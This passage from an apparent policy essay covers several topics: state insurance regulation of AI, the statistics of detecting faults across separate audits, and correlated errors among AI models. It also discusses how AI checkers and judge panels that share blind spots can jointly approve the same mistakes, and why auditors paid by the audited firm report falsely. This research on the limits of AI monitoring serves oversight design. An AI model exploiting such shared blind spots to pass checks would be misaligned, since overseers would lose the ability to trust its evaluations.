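After 2000 the states required life insurers to hold larger reserves against some policies with long guarantees, which insurers thought excessive. From 2002, South Carolina and then other states let an insurance group set up a special company, called a captive, under easier rules. Suppose an insurer has to hold $100 against a set of policies but thinks $60 is enough. It pays a captive owned by its parent company to take over the risk. The captive might hold $60 in real assets and cover the other $40 with a bank's letter of credit or a promise from the parent, which the insurer generally couldn't have counted on its own books. The customer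 still has a policy with the original insurer, whose accounts now look stronger. Captives' accounts are often confidential, so regulators, rating agencies and customers in other states may not see what backs the captive's obligations.

Koijen and Yogo found that life insurance and annuity obligations moved to such companies grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. Insurers that used them held about half the market, and by 2012 these insurers were passing on 25 cents of every dollar they insured, up from 2 cents in 2002. In a 2013 working-paper version, Koijen and Yogo calculated that counting the captives' risks would lower the average user's credit rating by three notches and make default about 3.5 times as likely. That estimate rests on assumptions about what the captives hold, because the real figures were mostly secret.

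Insurers replied that the required reserves were far higher than they would ever need, and that captives only financed the excess. They also pointed out that regulators approved the deals and that lower costs kept policies affordable. Koijen and Yogo accept that captives could reduce prices, and no wave of failures followed. In 2013 New York's financial regulator found $48 billion of these arrangements at insurers in its state and called for a national moratorium, but the other states didn't agree to one. From 2015 the NAIC instead required insurers to back part of the reserves on new deals with solid assets, and it later replaced the reserve formula that insurers had complained about. The states fixed much of the problem about twelve years after it began.

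A new case raised the same worry this year. Insurers controlled by Mark Walter, chief executive of the investment firm Guggenheim Partners, are under federal investigation. They have disclosed that they should have labelled more than $20 billion of loans as affiliated, meaning connected to the insurers' own group, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). Marc Rowan, who runs the investment company Apollo, faulted Delaware's regulators for missing the mislabelling and warned that states may loosen their rules to attract insurers. Apollo owns a large life insurer that competes with Walter's, so Rowan is not a neutral critic. The NAIC told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the state system was "adapting prudential standards as markets evolve" and referred questions about the insurers to Delaware.

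The shared database is of limited help with this kind of error, because if an insurer files a loan under the wrong heading, analysts in every state see the same wrong entry. Somebody has to check the loan itself, and under the home-state system that is mostly the job of the insurer's home-state department.

### A bulletin, and a test that Colorado has yet to write

Insurers now use AI to set prices, decide whom to cover, process claims and look for fraud. The states have responded much as they did to earlier problems, by drafting a common text and letting each state decide whether to adopt it.

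In the model bulletin adopted by NAIC (2023), regulators remind insurers that decisions made with AI must obey the same laws as any other decision. They also expect insurers to keep a written program for governing their AI systems, and examiners may ask to see the program. The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation (InsuranceNewsNet, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*), so it mostly explains how regulators interpret existing laws.

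By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had issued the bulletin (NAIC, 2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance, all of which predate the bulletin except New York's. The other 22 states had neither. Twenty-one of the 25 adoptions came in 2024, four in 2025, and none in the first four months of 2026. A state without the bulletin can still apply its ordinary insurance law to a bad model, so the gap is smaller than it looks. According to a law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*, there did not yet appear to be significant enforcement in spring 2025, even in states that had adopted the bulletin.

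Colorado went further in 2021, when its legislature barred insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or certain other traits. Outside data can include credit scores, shopping habits and court records. Regulators first applied the law to life insurers in 2023. In August 2025 they extended the rules to private car insurance and health plans, which had to be able to show compliance from July 2026, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025).

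The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have a system for finding out whether their data and models could discriminate by race, and to correct any discrimination they detect through quantitative tests. The Division is supposed to specify those tests, and in September 2023 it circulated a draft for life insurers. Since insurers don't usually record an applicant's race, they would have estimated it from names and addresses, then compared approval rates and premiums between groups. A gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would have led to further tests to find which data caused it.

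That would have been a central standard for local testing, with results that regulators could compare across companies. The Division has not adopted it. According to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, life insurers asked how to describe their testing in a report due in December 2024, when there were no testing rules. The Division excused them from that part of the report. A later version of the bulletin gives car and health insurers the same exemption until the testing rules exist, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. More than five years after the law passed, Colorado insurers must govern their models but have no official test to run on them.

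Other states are still finding out what AI insurers use. California has asked insurers about their AI systems and outside vendors, with answers due on December 30, and will use the replies to decide whether it needs more safeguards (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). It has also told insurers to assess how AI could affect their finances (Insurance Journal, *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers*, 2026). Connecticut has proposed requiring insurers to test the AI they use in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis and to have a way to halt unauthorized AI actions, Rodriguez reported on December 4 in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (2026).

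### The NAIC's questionnaire

In 2025 the NAIC proposed a common set of questions for examiners, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. It has four parts. In the first, an insurer counts its AI systems and models in each area of the business, such as underwriting, claims and fraud detection, and identifies which ones affect consumers directly or could materially affect its finances. In the second, it describes how it governs them. The third covers its highest-risk models in more detail, and the fourth covers the data that go into models.

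Twelve states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Colorado, began a pilot in March 2026. The states chose to take part, according to February minutes from NAIC (2026). Florida joined although it had not issued the bulletin. They held weekly calls and data science training sessions. When an insurer belonged to a larger group, the states coordinated to avoid sending it the same request several times, according to June minutes from NAIC (2026).

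By June the states were at different stages. Some were reading answers to the opening questions, at least one had reached the questions on high-risk models, and others had not sent anything. Some used the questions in an examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate survey, according to an August packet from NAIC (2026). States could also change the questions, which suits a pilot but makes the answers harder to combine. Regulators and insurers both found some definitions unclear, including when an AI system counts as material.

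Insurers objected that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but not for them, and that a bad result could lead to penalties (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, 2025). Consumer advocates, by contrast, complained that the NAIC is too close to the industry, according to *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025), part of a series on commissioners who leave for corporate or lobbying jobs. The regulators planned to consider a final version of the evaluation tool at their fall meeting, but Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, had already said that no state would have to use it (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, 2025).

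### Whether anyone has found a faulty model

The June and August minutes cover definitions, timetables and training, and they mention no faulty model. Examinations are confidential, so a state may have found one and had it corrected. But the questionnaire is not well designed to find one, because regulators ask what models a company has and how it tests them without running the models on test cases themselves. An insurer with a careful inventory could give excellent answers even if its claims model were biased.

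Edin Imsirovic, of the insurance rating agency AM Best, told the regulators in August that a policy document was not enough. He advised them to ask for examples, such as a time when monitoring led a company to restrict a model or when an employee overruled one. He said a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to any changes. When Ommen asked whether companies were putting their procedures in writing, Imsirovic said he mostly heard about them in conversation and had not seen much documentation.

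State regulators have successfully investigated decision software before. Allstate used Colossus, an outside vendor's program that suggests how much to offer people injured in car accidents. Examiners from several states found that Allstate had not adjusted the program consistently across regions, although they did not find systematic underpayment. In a 2010 settlement with more than forty states, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million and change how it managed the software. The examiners could do this because they had the legal power to see the claims files, a power most private auditors of AI lack. But the settlement addressed only Allstate's use of Colossus and did not cover other insurers that had bought it.

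The states have also corrected a fault that many companies shared. Around 2011, auditors working for the states discovered that life insurers were checking a federal list of deaths to stop paying annuities, but were not using it to find families owed a death benefit. Several states investigated together and settled with one insurer after another. MetLife agreed in 2012 to pay the states $40 million and to search for unpaid beneficiaries. It helped that anyone could find the fault by comparing a list of customers with a list of the dead. A flaw in a pricing model would be much harder to find.

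### How a finding in one state reaches the others

The NAIC keeps databases of consumer complaints and of formal actions against insurers, which regulators in every state can search. These work better than letters between hospitals, but they share a weakness with the National Practitioner Data Bank. If an examiner persuades an insurer to fix a model without a formal order, there may be nothing to record.

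The twelve states in the AI pilot could warn each other on their weekly calls. The draft questionnaire the NAIC published in August leaves the confidentiality of each insurer's answers to the law of the state that asked. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026), a law firm's guide for insurers, notes that states would rely on their own examination powers to keep pilot responses confidential. An insurer that has answered one state can tell the next, which may accept the same answers. This reduces paperwork, but it also means the next state may rely on a review it did not do, as states already do with financial examinations.

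Shared vendors are the harder problem. Imsirovic warned the regulators that many insurers may rely on the same models, data or cloud providers while each sees only its own dependence, so one weakness could affect many companies at once. A vendor can also change a model's behaviour without any change by the insurer. State insurance departments mainly license insurance companies, and a department that questions ten of them may learn a good deal about how each manages its vendors without examining the vendors' models.

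A separate NAIC group has proposed a framework that would set standards for outside firms that supply insurers with pricing, underwriting, claims and fraud models (Mitchell Williams, *National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) Spring 2026 Meeting Summary*, 2026). The group was still discussing revisions in March (Silverstein, *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*, 2026). There is a precedent, since states already license the organizations that pool insurers' loss data and supply many companies with the figures they use to set rates. Without something similar for AI vendors, a state that finds a fault in a vendor's model can order insurers to stop using it there, but the model can stay in use in other states until their regulators find the fault or hear about it.

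## Can separate audits see a fault that all sites share?

A state that finds a fault in an insurance vendor's model can warn the others, but some state has to find it first. If the fault does only a little extra harm in each place, any one state may be unable to detect it. Detection depends on how many cases each auditor sees, and on whether the auditors work differently enough for one to notice what the others miss.

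### How many patients it takes

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI tool is harming patients. It compares a group treated with the tool to a similar group treated without it. Call the share of patients harmed without the tool p0, the share harmed with it p1, and the number of patients the hospital needs in each group n. A standard approximation is:

n = 7.84 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

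The 7.84 comes from two choices the hospital makes. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tool makes no difference (the significance level), and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the harm if the harm is real (the power). The matching values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.84. The part in square brackets accounts for chance variation within the two groups. The gap between p1 and p0 matters most, because detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many patients.

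The figures in the following cases are invented. Fifty hospitals use the same tool, and each has 800 patients a year in each group. A design fault raises the rate of harm from 1% to 1.5% at all of them. The formula gives a required sample of about 7,740 patients per group. One hospital would need almost ten years to reach that number, and the vendor would probably have replaced the tool by then. The fifty hospitals together have 40,000 patients a year in each group, so they would need about ten weeks.

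In a typical year, each hospital would see eight harmed patients in the group without the tool and twelve in the group with it. A gap of four often arises by chance. Across all fifty hospitals, the counts would be about 400 and 600, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The staff at each hospital could do everything right and still lack enough evidence to find the fault.

Now suppose the tool is sound but one of the fifty hospitals has set it up wrongly, like the hospital whose sepsis alert read lactate in the wrong units, and harm there rises from 1% to 3%. That hospital needs only about 764 patients per group to detect the problem, which takes under a year. The average across all fifty hospitals rises only from 1% to 1.04%, and detecting that change would take about 989,000 patients per group, or roughly 25 years of pooled records.

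The national body could avoid this by splitting the results by site, but it would then need records that identify the hospital and would have to make fifty comparisons instead of one.

Pooling results also can't fix a biased comparison. If doctors mostly use the tool on their sickest patients, patients treated with it will do worse at every hospital, and pooling data from fifty hospitals will make auditors more confident in the wrong conclusion than data from one would.

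### What one hospital's alarm means

If twenty hospitals test a sound model and each accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of them raises an alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With fifty hospitals it is 92%. A single hospital's warning is therefore weak evidence that the model is faulty everywhere. To interpret the warning, other hospitals need to know how many places ran the same test and found nothing. A register that collects only adverse reports, as the National Practitioner Data Bank does for doctors, doesn't include that number.

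A central analyst who checks fifty hospitals separately has the same problem with false alarms. One common remedy is to divide the 5% risk among the fifty tests, allowing each only 0.1%. The 7.84 in the formula then becomes about 17.1, so the hospital where harm tripled needs about 1,660 patients per group instead of 764, and detection takes two years instead of one. Staff at that hospital, who test only their own site, can use the 5% threshold. This is an advantage of local review, though it shrinks if the staff are also checking dozens of other tools and outcomes.

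Hospitals that won't share records can still find evidence of a shared fault by sharing their audit verdicts. With the fault that raises harm from 1% to 1.5% everywhere, each hospital has about a 14% chance of a statistically significant result in its first year. About seven of the fifty would report that the tool seemed harmful, compared with one or two if it were sound. A professional society that only counted the verdicts, including the negative ones, would have good reason to investigate after a year. That is slower than the ten weeks pooled records would take, but much faster than ten years.

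### Flaws that no auditor can see

Auditors may have plenty of evidence and still miss a flaw because they all look for it in the same way. If twenty auditors instead examined a model independently, and each had a 20% chance of catching a given flaw, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%. This is a strong argument for having many independent auditors, even mediocre ones.

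But suppose that 40% of flaws are shared blind spots, invisible to all twenty. If s is the invisible share, q is each auditor's chance of catching a visible flaw, and k is the number of auditors, the chance that somebody catches a flaw is:

(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]

Suppose 40% of flaws are invisible to all the auditors (s = 0.4), and each of 20 auditors (k = 20) independently has a 20% chance of catching any other flaw (q = 0.2). Together they would catch 59% of flaws, and adding more auditors who work the same way could not raise that above 60%. A 21st similar auditor would add less than a fifth of a percentage point, while one whose different method caught a fifth of the flaws the others can't see would add eight points.

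An auditor's own record won't reveal the problem. Each auditor in this example catches 12% of all flaws. Someone who knew that figure and assumed the auditors were independent would expect twenty of them together to catch 92% of flaws, but they catch only 59%. Finding the problem requires giving all the auditors the same cases and comparing which flaws each one misses.

Separate audits can miss the same fault when sites share a document, like the consent template behind the 23 ethics boards' approvals in the SUPPORT trial, or a supplier. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, point out that a few companies supply general-purpose models to the makers of millions of other products, who have little control over those models. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together.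 Nearly two-thirds of these proposed an auditing method instead of applying an existing one. What the auditors could examine depended heavily on the information they could get.

Auditors increasingly use AI models as checkers too, for instance to grade another model's answers. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks, it will approve those mistakes.

### How often AI systems fail together

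Researchers began studying this problem in hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define "algorithmic monoculture" as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They showed mathematically that it can do harm even in normal times, whereas people had mostly worried that a sudden change in conditions would make everyone's decisions fail at once. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and each can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, they have the same ranking, and the second firm to hire takes the next name on the list. If they judge separately, the second firm gets a fresh opinion, which may correct a mistake in the first. Under some conditions, each firm does best for itself by choosing the algorithm, yet the two would hire better people overall if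 neither used it.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often every system fails the same person, such as an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. It divided that rate by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated, so a result above 1 means that the systems fail the same people more often than chance would explain. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed more of the same people. Systems built on the same general-purpose model did so only sometimes, depending on how developers adapted it. A shared component is therefore a reason to suspect a shared fault, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

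Commercial products from different companies also fail together. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues compared three commercial systems on each of eleven datasets in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). On one dataset of faces labelled by emotion, the systems were wrong on 28%, 34% and 39% of the pictures. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have been wrong on about 4% of the pictures, but they were all wrong on 15%. These pictures did not seem especially hard, because Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling the ones they looked at.

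Improving one product did little for the people whom every product had failed. When a company updated its system, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both competitors had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Human experts may be no more independent of one another than AI models are. Toups and colleagues compared skin-disease models with board-certified dermatologists and found that the doctors agreed with each other, rightly or wrongly, more than the models did.

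Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but also among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern holds, models may share more blind spots as they improve.

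Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews at all. If the employers' choices of applicants had been unrelated, the share would have been 0.3%.

### What a panel of checkers is worth

A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to about k / [1 + (k − 1)r] independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to nine language models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above 2.6.

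All nine models on the panel were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The panel was barely more accurate than its best member, and on two other sets of questions it was less accurate. Several of these models are no longer current, but better models were found to make more similar mistakes, so there is little reason to expect a panel of newer ones to be more independent.

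A panel can also look more reliable than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cancels most of the random error, so the result looks precise, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

Some shared errors come from a convention that every model has learned. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models unanimously gave answers that were marked wrong on six of 198 questions. It sets two of these aside and traces the other four to a shared habit or assumption. On one physics problem, all four models counted a particle's revolutions in the same mistaken way and answered 2,500 instead of the correct 3,536. Any check that relied on disagreement between the models would have missed this error.

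Choosing checkers from different companies may do little to stop them from making the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by having pairs of models judge whether the same claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. But both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family, and on a second measure the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Joint mistakes depend on how often each checker is wrong as well as on how similar the checkers are, so adding a different but less accurate checker may not help.

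Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore have been right more than 94.8% of the time, a real counterpart to the 60% ceiling in the illustration. Estimating the shared failure rate from how often pairs of models failed together gave only about 2%. Chen proved that comparing models in pairs can't determine how often all of them fail at once. Somebody has to run every model on the same cases to find out, and the same surely applies to auditors.

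The 40% in the illustration was invented, but these studies suggest it is plausible. Toups and colleagues often found that all three systems failed on about half of the cases that the best one got wrong. In Kohli's panel of nine, the share was about 18%. These are mistakes on test questions, not flaws in products that human auditors have examined, so they are only a rough guide.

Some researchers think worries about monoculture go too far. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a single shared system can match many separate ones by combining their estimates. In its simulations, this kind of shared system did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the damage in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave. Both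 papers study the quality of hiring rather than the detection of flaws, but the first argument also applies to auditing. Finding a shared fault depends on the number of different methods, not the number of organizations, so one national body using twenty methods could catch faults that twenty private auditors using the same method would miss. But a national body might also settle on a single method and miss something for years, as NIST did with racial differences in face recognition.

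Auditors can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Among the false claims that two models both accepted, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors. It can't expose a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. Auditors could run a similar check on the sepsis alert by comparing its scores for one made-up patient with and without a normal blood test, and they would need no record of harm.

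### Pooling records that stay where they are

Hospitals can analyze their data together without handing over patients' records. In federated analysis, each organization keeps its own data, runs the same program on it, and sends back only summary results.

The largest American example is Sentinel, which the FDA set up after Congress told it in 2007 to actively monitor the safety of medicines already on the market. According to FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*, insurers and other health organizations convert their records into a common format. An operations center writes a program for each study, which the organizations run behind their own firewalls. They return results that don't identify patients, and the center combines these for the FDA, which has no direct access to the records. The organizations are currently adding new data on about 138.7 million people, according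 to Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

A published report described an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. Because a single case is weak evidence, the FDA used its national Sentinel system to see how children were using these drugs and how often their blood sugar dropped. Based on that and other evidence, it approved new warnings on beta-blocker labels, which reach everyone who prescribes the drugs.

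The network's studies from 2022 to 2024 contributed to one product withdrawal and four labelling changes, according to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). In 17 studies the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. The FDA also runs broad searches of the data for unsuspected side effects. Two of these have produced statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after an initial look. Searches that cover so many possible side effects can be expected to produce some alerts of this kind, so a network needs somebody with the time and authority to dismiss them.

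Sentinel also has large gaps. In those three years, the FDA judged that Sentinel's main system could not study 134 safety concerns. Apart from some questions about pregnancy, the most common reason was that the data, mostly insurance claims, lack clinical detail. A late sepsis diagnosis would probably be hard to find in these records, because a claim shows what a hospital billed for, not when someone should have noticed the infection.

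### What a network still needs from a centre

Sentinel has a regulator behind it, but other networks pool results without one. *Cumulus* describes a network of four hospitals and a regional health records exchange in which no central authority can query any member's patient records. Each site calculates a standard set of counts and sends them in. In Britain, *HEalth Data Research OMOP Network (HERON‐UK)* covers 57 million people through seven organizations that hold their data. Its coordinating centre writes the analysis programs but can't see the raw records. Neither network needs a body that can impose fines, but each still has a common design that somebody wrote and maintains.

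The members have to record the same things in the same way. *A Regulatory Perspective on a UK Federated Data Network* reports that differences in data, data quality and local access rules have slowed studies that combine several sources. Local rules can also hide the pattern a network is looking for. In HERON-UK, organizations withhold any count below a minimum they set themselves, so that nobody can identify a patient from a small number. Suppose the 200 hospitals with the faulty sepsis alert each had three late diagnoses a year and withheld counts below five. The network would receive none of the 600 cases. A network can avoid this, for example by adding up several years before reporting, but its members have to agree on the method in advance.

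Somebody also has to make sure that the data are kept. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested federated monitoring of two commercial AI tools for reading chest X-rays at two hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the monitoring platform. At the first site, the platform flagged a few changes in how often the tools reported particular findings. The team ran many statistical tests without adjusting for their number, so they acknowledge that some of the alerts may be due to chance. Results from the second site could have helped show whether the changes came from the tools or from the first hospital group. But the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and by the time the team extracted the second site's data, the records needed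 for this comparison were gone.

The platform looks for changes by comparing each tool's output with its own earlier output. Doctors therefore don't have to confirm every diagnosis, but the comparison can't reveal a fault that was present from the start. The sepsis alert that treats missing blood tests as normal would produce steady scores, and every hospital's monitor would show no change. If two hundred hospitals adopted this method, they would all miss such faults, and pooling their results would not reveal them.

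Federal authority also makes some studies easier to run. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* used Sentinel to combine data from four national insurers and one state's Medicaid program, which covers people on low incomes. Because the study counted as public health surveillance under the FDA's authority, it did not need ethics board approval, which a group of hospitals acting on its own might have to seek. When Sentinel can't answer a question about a serious risk, the FDA can require the drug's manufacturer to study it, which a voluntary network cannot do.

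For AI, a network would also need a record of which patients a tool had scored, as Panch and colleagues called for. Without it, the network can't separate patients treated with the tool from those treated without it, so even 40,000 patients a year in each group wouldn't help.

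## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with enough cases and a good method can still fail to report a fault. If the audited company hired the auditor, a clean report makes repeat business more likely, and a critical one may send the company to a competitor. Price competition makes this worse, because an auditor who has already decided on a clean report can save money by skipping the tests.

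### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. A court ordered the audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. The firm sends its report to the factory and the state pollution regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator certified auditors and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

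In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing who hired the auditors would make them more honest. Before the experiment, even the auditors agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

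The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers assigned each of the other factories an auditor at random, which it had to accept. They paid these auditors from a common pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

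Near the end, the colleges also took surprise readings at a sample of the factories that had kept the old system. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 7% of these factories over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

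The reform cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories it had been assigned than at factories that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from honest firms joining the scheme while dishonest ones stayed out. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of auditors' particulate readings falling just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

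A survey about six months after the last audit visits found that the reformed factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator issued its threats. It usually threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity when they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely when they were just over it, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report.

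The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no comparison group received the other changes without it. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. About 30% of the factories filed no report in a given year, and the reform did not change that. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the factories that didn't file included especially dirty ones.

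The result also bears on Hadfield and Clark's proposed regulatory market, in which the threat of losing a licence is meant to keep private regulators honest. Gujarat's auditors invented numbers even though they could lose their certification. But Hadfield and Clark also require the government to measure results, and nobody routinely checked the auditors' readings before the experiment. Gujarat is therefore evidence that a licence does little without checks, not that their whole scheme would fail.

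### What a common fund could do alone

Much of the Gujarat reform did not need a government. The researchers drew the auditors' names and paid them with money raised for the study, and colleges did the repeat readings. A trade association could do all of this by having its members pay into a fund that would choose the auditors, set their fee and hire someone else to repeat some of the work. Hospitals could set up such a fund for AI audits and for accreditation, since they now pay their accreditors directly.

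The state compelled the factories to take part. The regulator notified each factory of the new rules by letter, and the factory could not dismiss an auditor it disliked. A member of a voluntary fund, however, could resign and hire a more lenient auditor. Large buyers might prevent this by refusing to buy from vendors outside the fund, which would work best where a few hospital chains buy most of a product. The fund would also need a contractual right to enter members' premises or run tests on their software.

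Penalties are harder to replace. The factories that cleaned up were mostly those with reason to fear the regulator, so a fund that produced honest reports but led to no penalties would probably have changed much less. An AI vendor might fear losing customers instead, but only if its customers saw the reports.

### Reputation and liability

The main argument for leaving these arrangements alone is that auditors depend on their reputations. A certificate is worthless if buyers think the auditor gives one to everybody, so an established firm should be unwilling to risk its name for a single client. Courts can also make careless auditors pay damages. The reputation argument has some support even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found in related work that auditors known for accuracy could charge somewhat more.

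Food safety is a good test of private auditing because manufacturers and shops often require their suppliers to get a certificate from a private auditor. In 2008 AIB International, a long-established inspection company, rated a Georgia plant owned by the Peanut Corporation of America "superior". The peanut company had paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. Within months, salmonella in its products started an outbreak that sickened more than 700 people and may have contributed to nine deaths. The plant's own tests had repeatedly found salmonella, but managers had shipped the products anyway. Other companies had to recall thousands of products made with its peanut butter and paste.

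Years before the outbreak, Nestlé sent its own inspectors to the company's plants and refused to buy from it. Those inspectors worked for a customer that would suffer if the food was bad, so they had no reason to please the supplier. But Nestlé's finding did not protect the supplier's other customers, just as Baylor's doubts about its surgeon did not protect the next hospital's patients. Public inspection did no better than the private audit, since Georgia officials, who made some of their visits on the FDA's behalf, had noted only minor problems at the plant.

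In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, 96 points out of 100 and a "superior" rating. Within about a week, people began to fall ill with listeria from its cantaloupes, and 33 died. The farm had hired the audit company, which sent a subcontractor. The auditor noted on the form that the farm washed its melons without a disinfectant, but this hardly affected the score. An independent auditor using the same form might have given the same 96 points, so changing who paid would probably not have been enough.

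Reputation failed in both cases partly because the people at risk never saw the certificates. Shoppers didn't know who had audited the peanut butter, and a food company that needs a certificate to satisfy its customers may care more about having one than about its accuracy. Liability came too late, since victims' families sued the company behind the Jensen audit only after investigators had traced the outbreak to one farm. A job applicant rejected by biased software has no illness to trace and usually can't tell that anything went wrong.

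Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had far more to lose than Enron's fees. It earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. The total was well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but losing Enron would have been a disaster for the Houston partners who handled the account. The market did punish Andersen, which the scandal destroyed in 2002, but the prospect of that punishment had not kept the audits honest.

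Who pays also influences credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake with a company. Duflo and colleagues conclude that even a market with only a few large, well-known firms does not keep reports reliable without regulation.

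The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron, decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. New rules also limited the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission urged Congress to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress declined. Raji and colleagues cite the comparison in which auditors open to inspection did better work, which suggests that oversight helps even when the client pays. Audit firms also had reason to fear the inspections. KPMG, one of the largest, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because some of its senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect.

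### New York City's audits of hiring software

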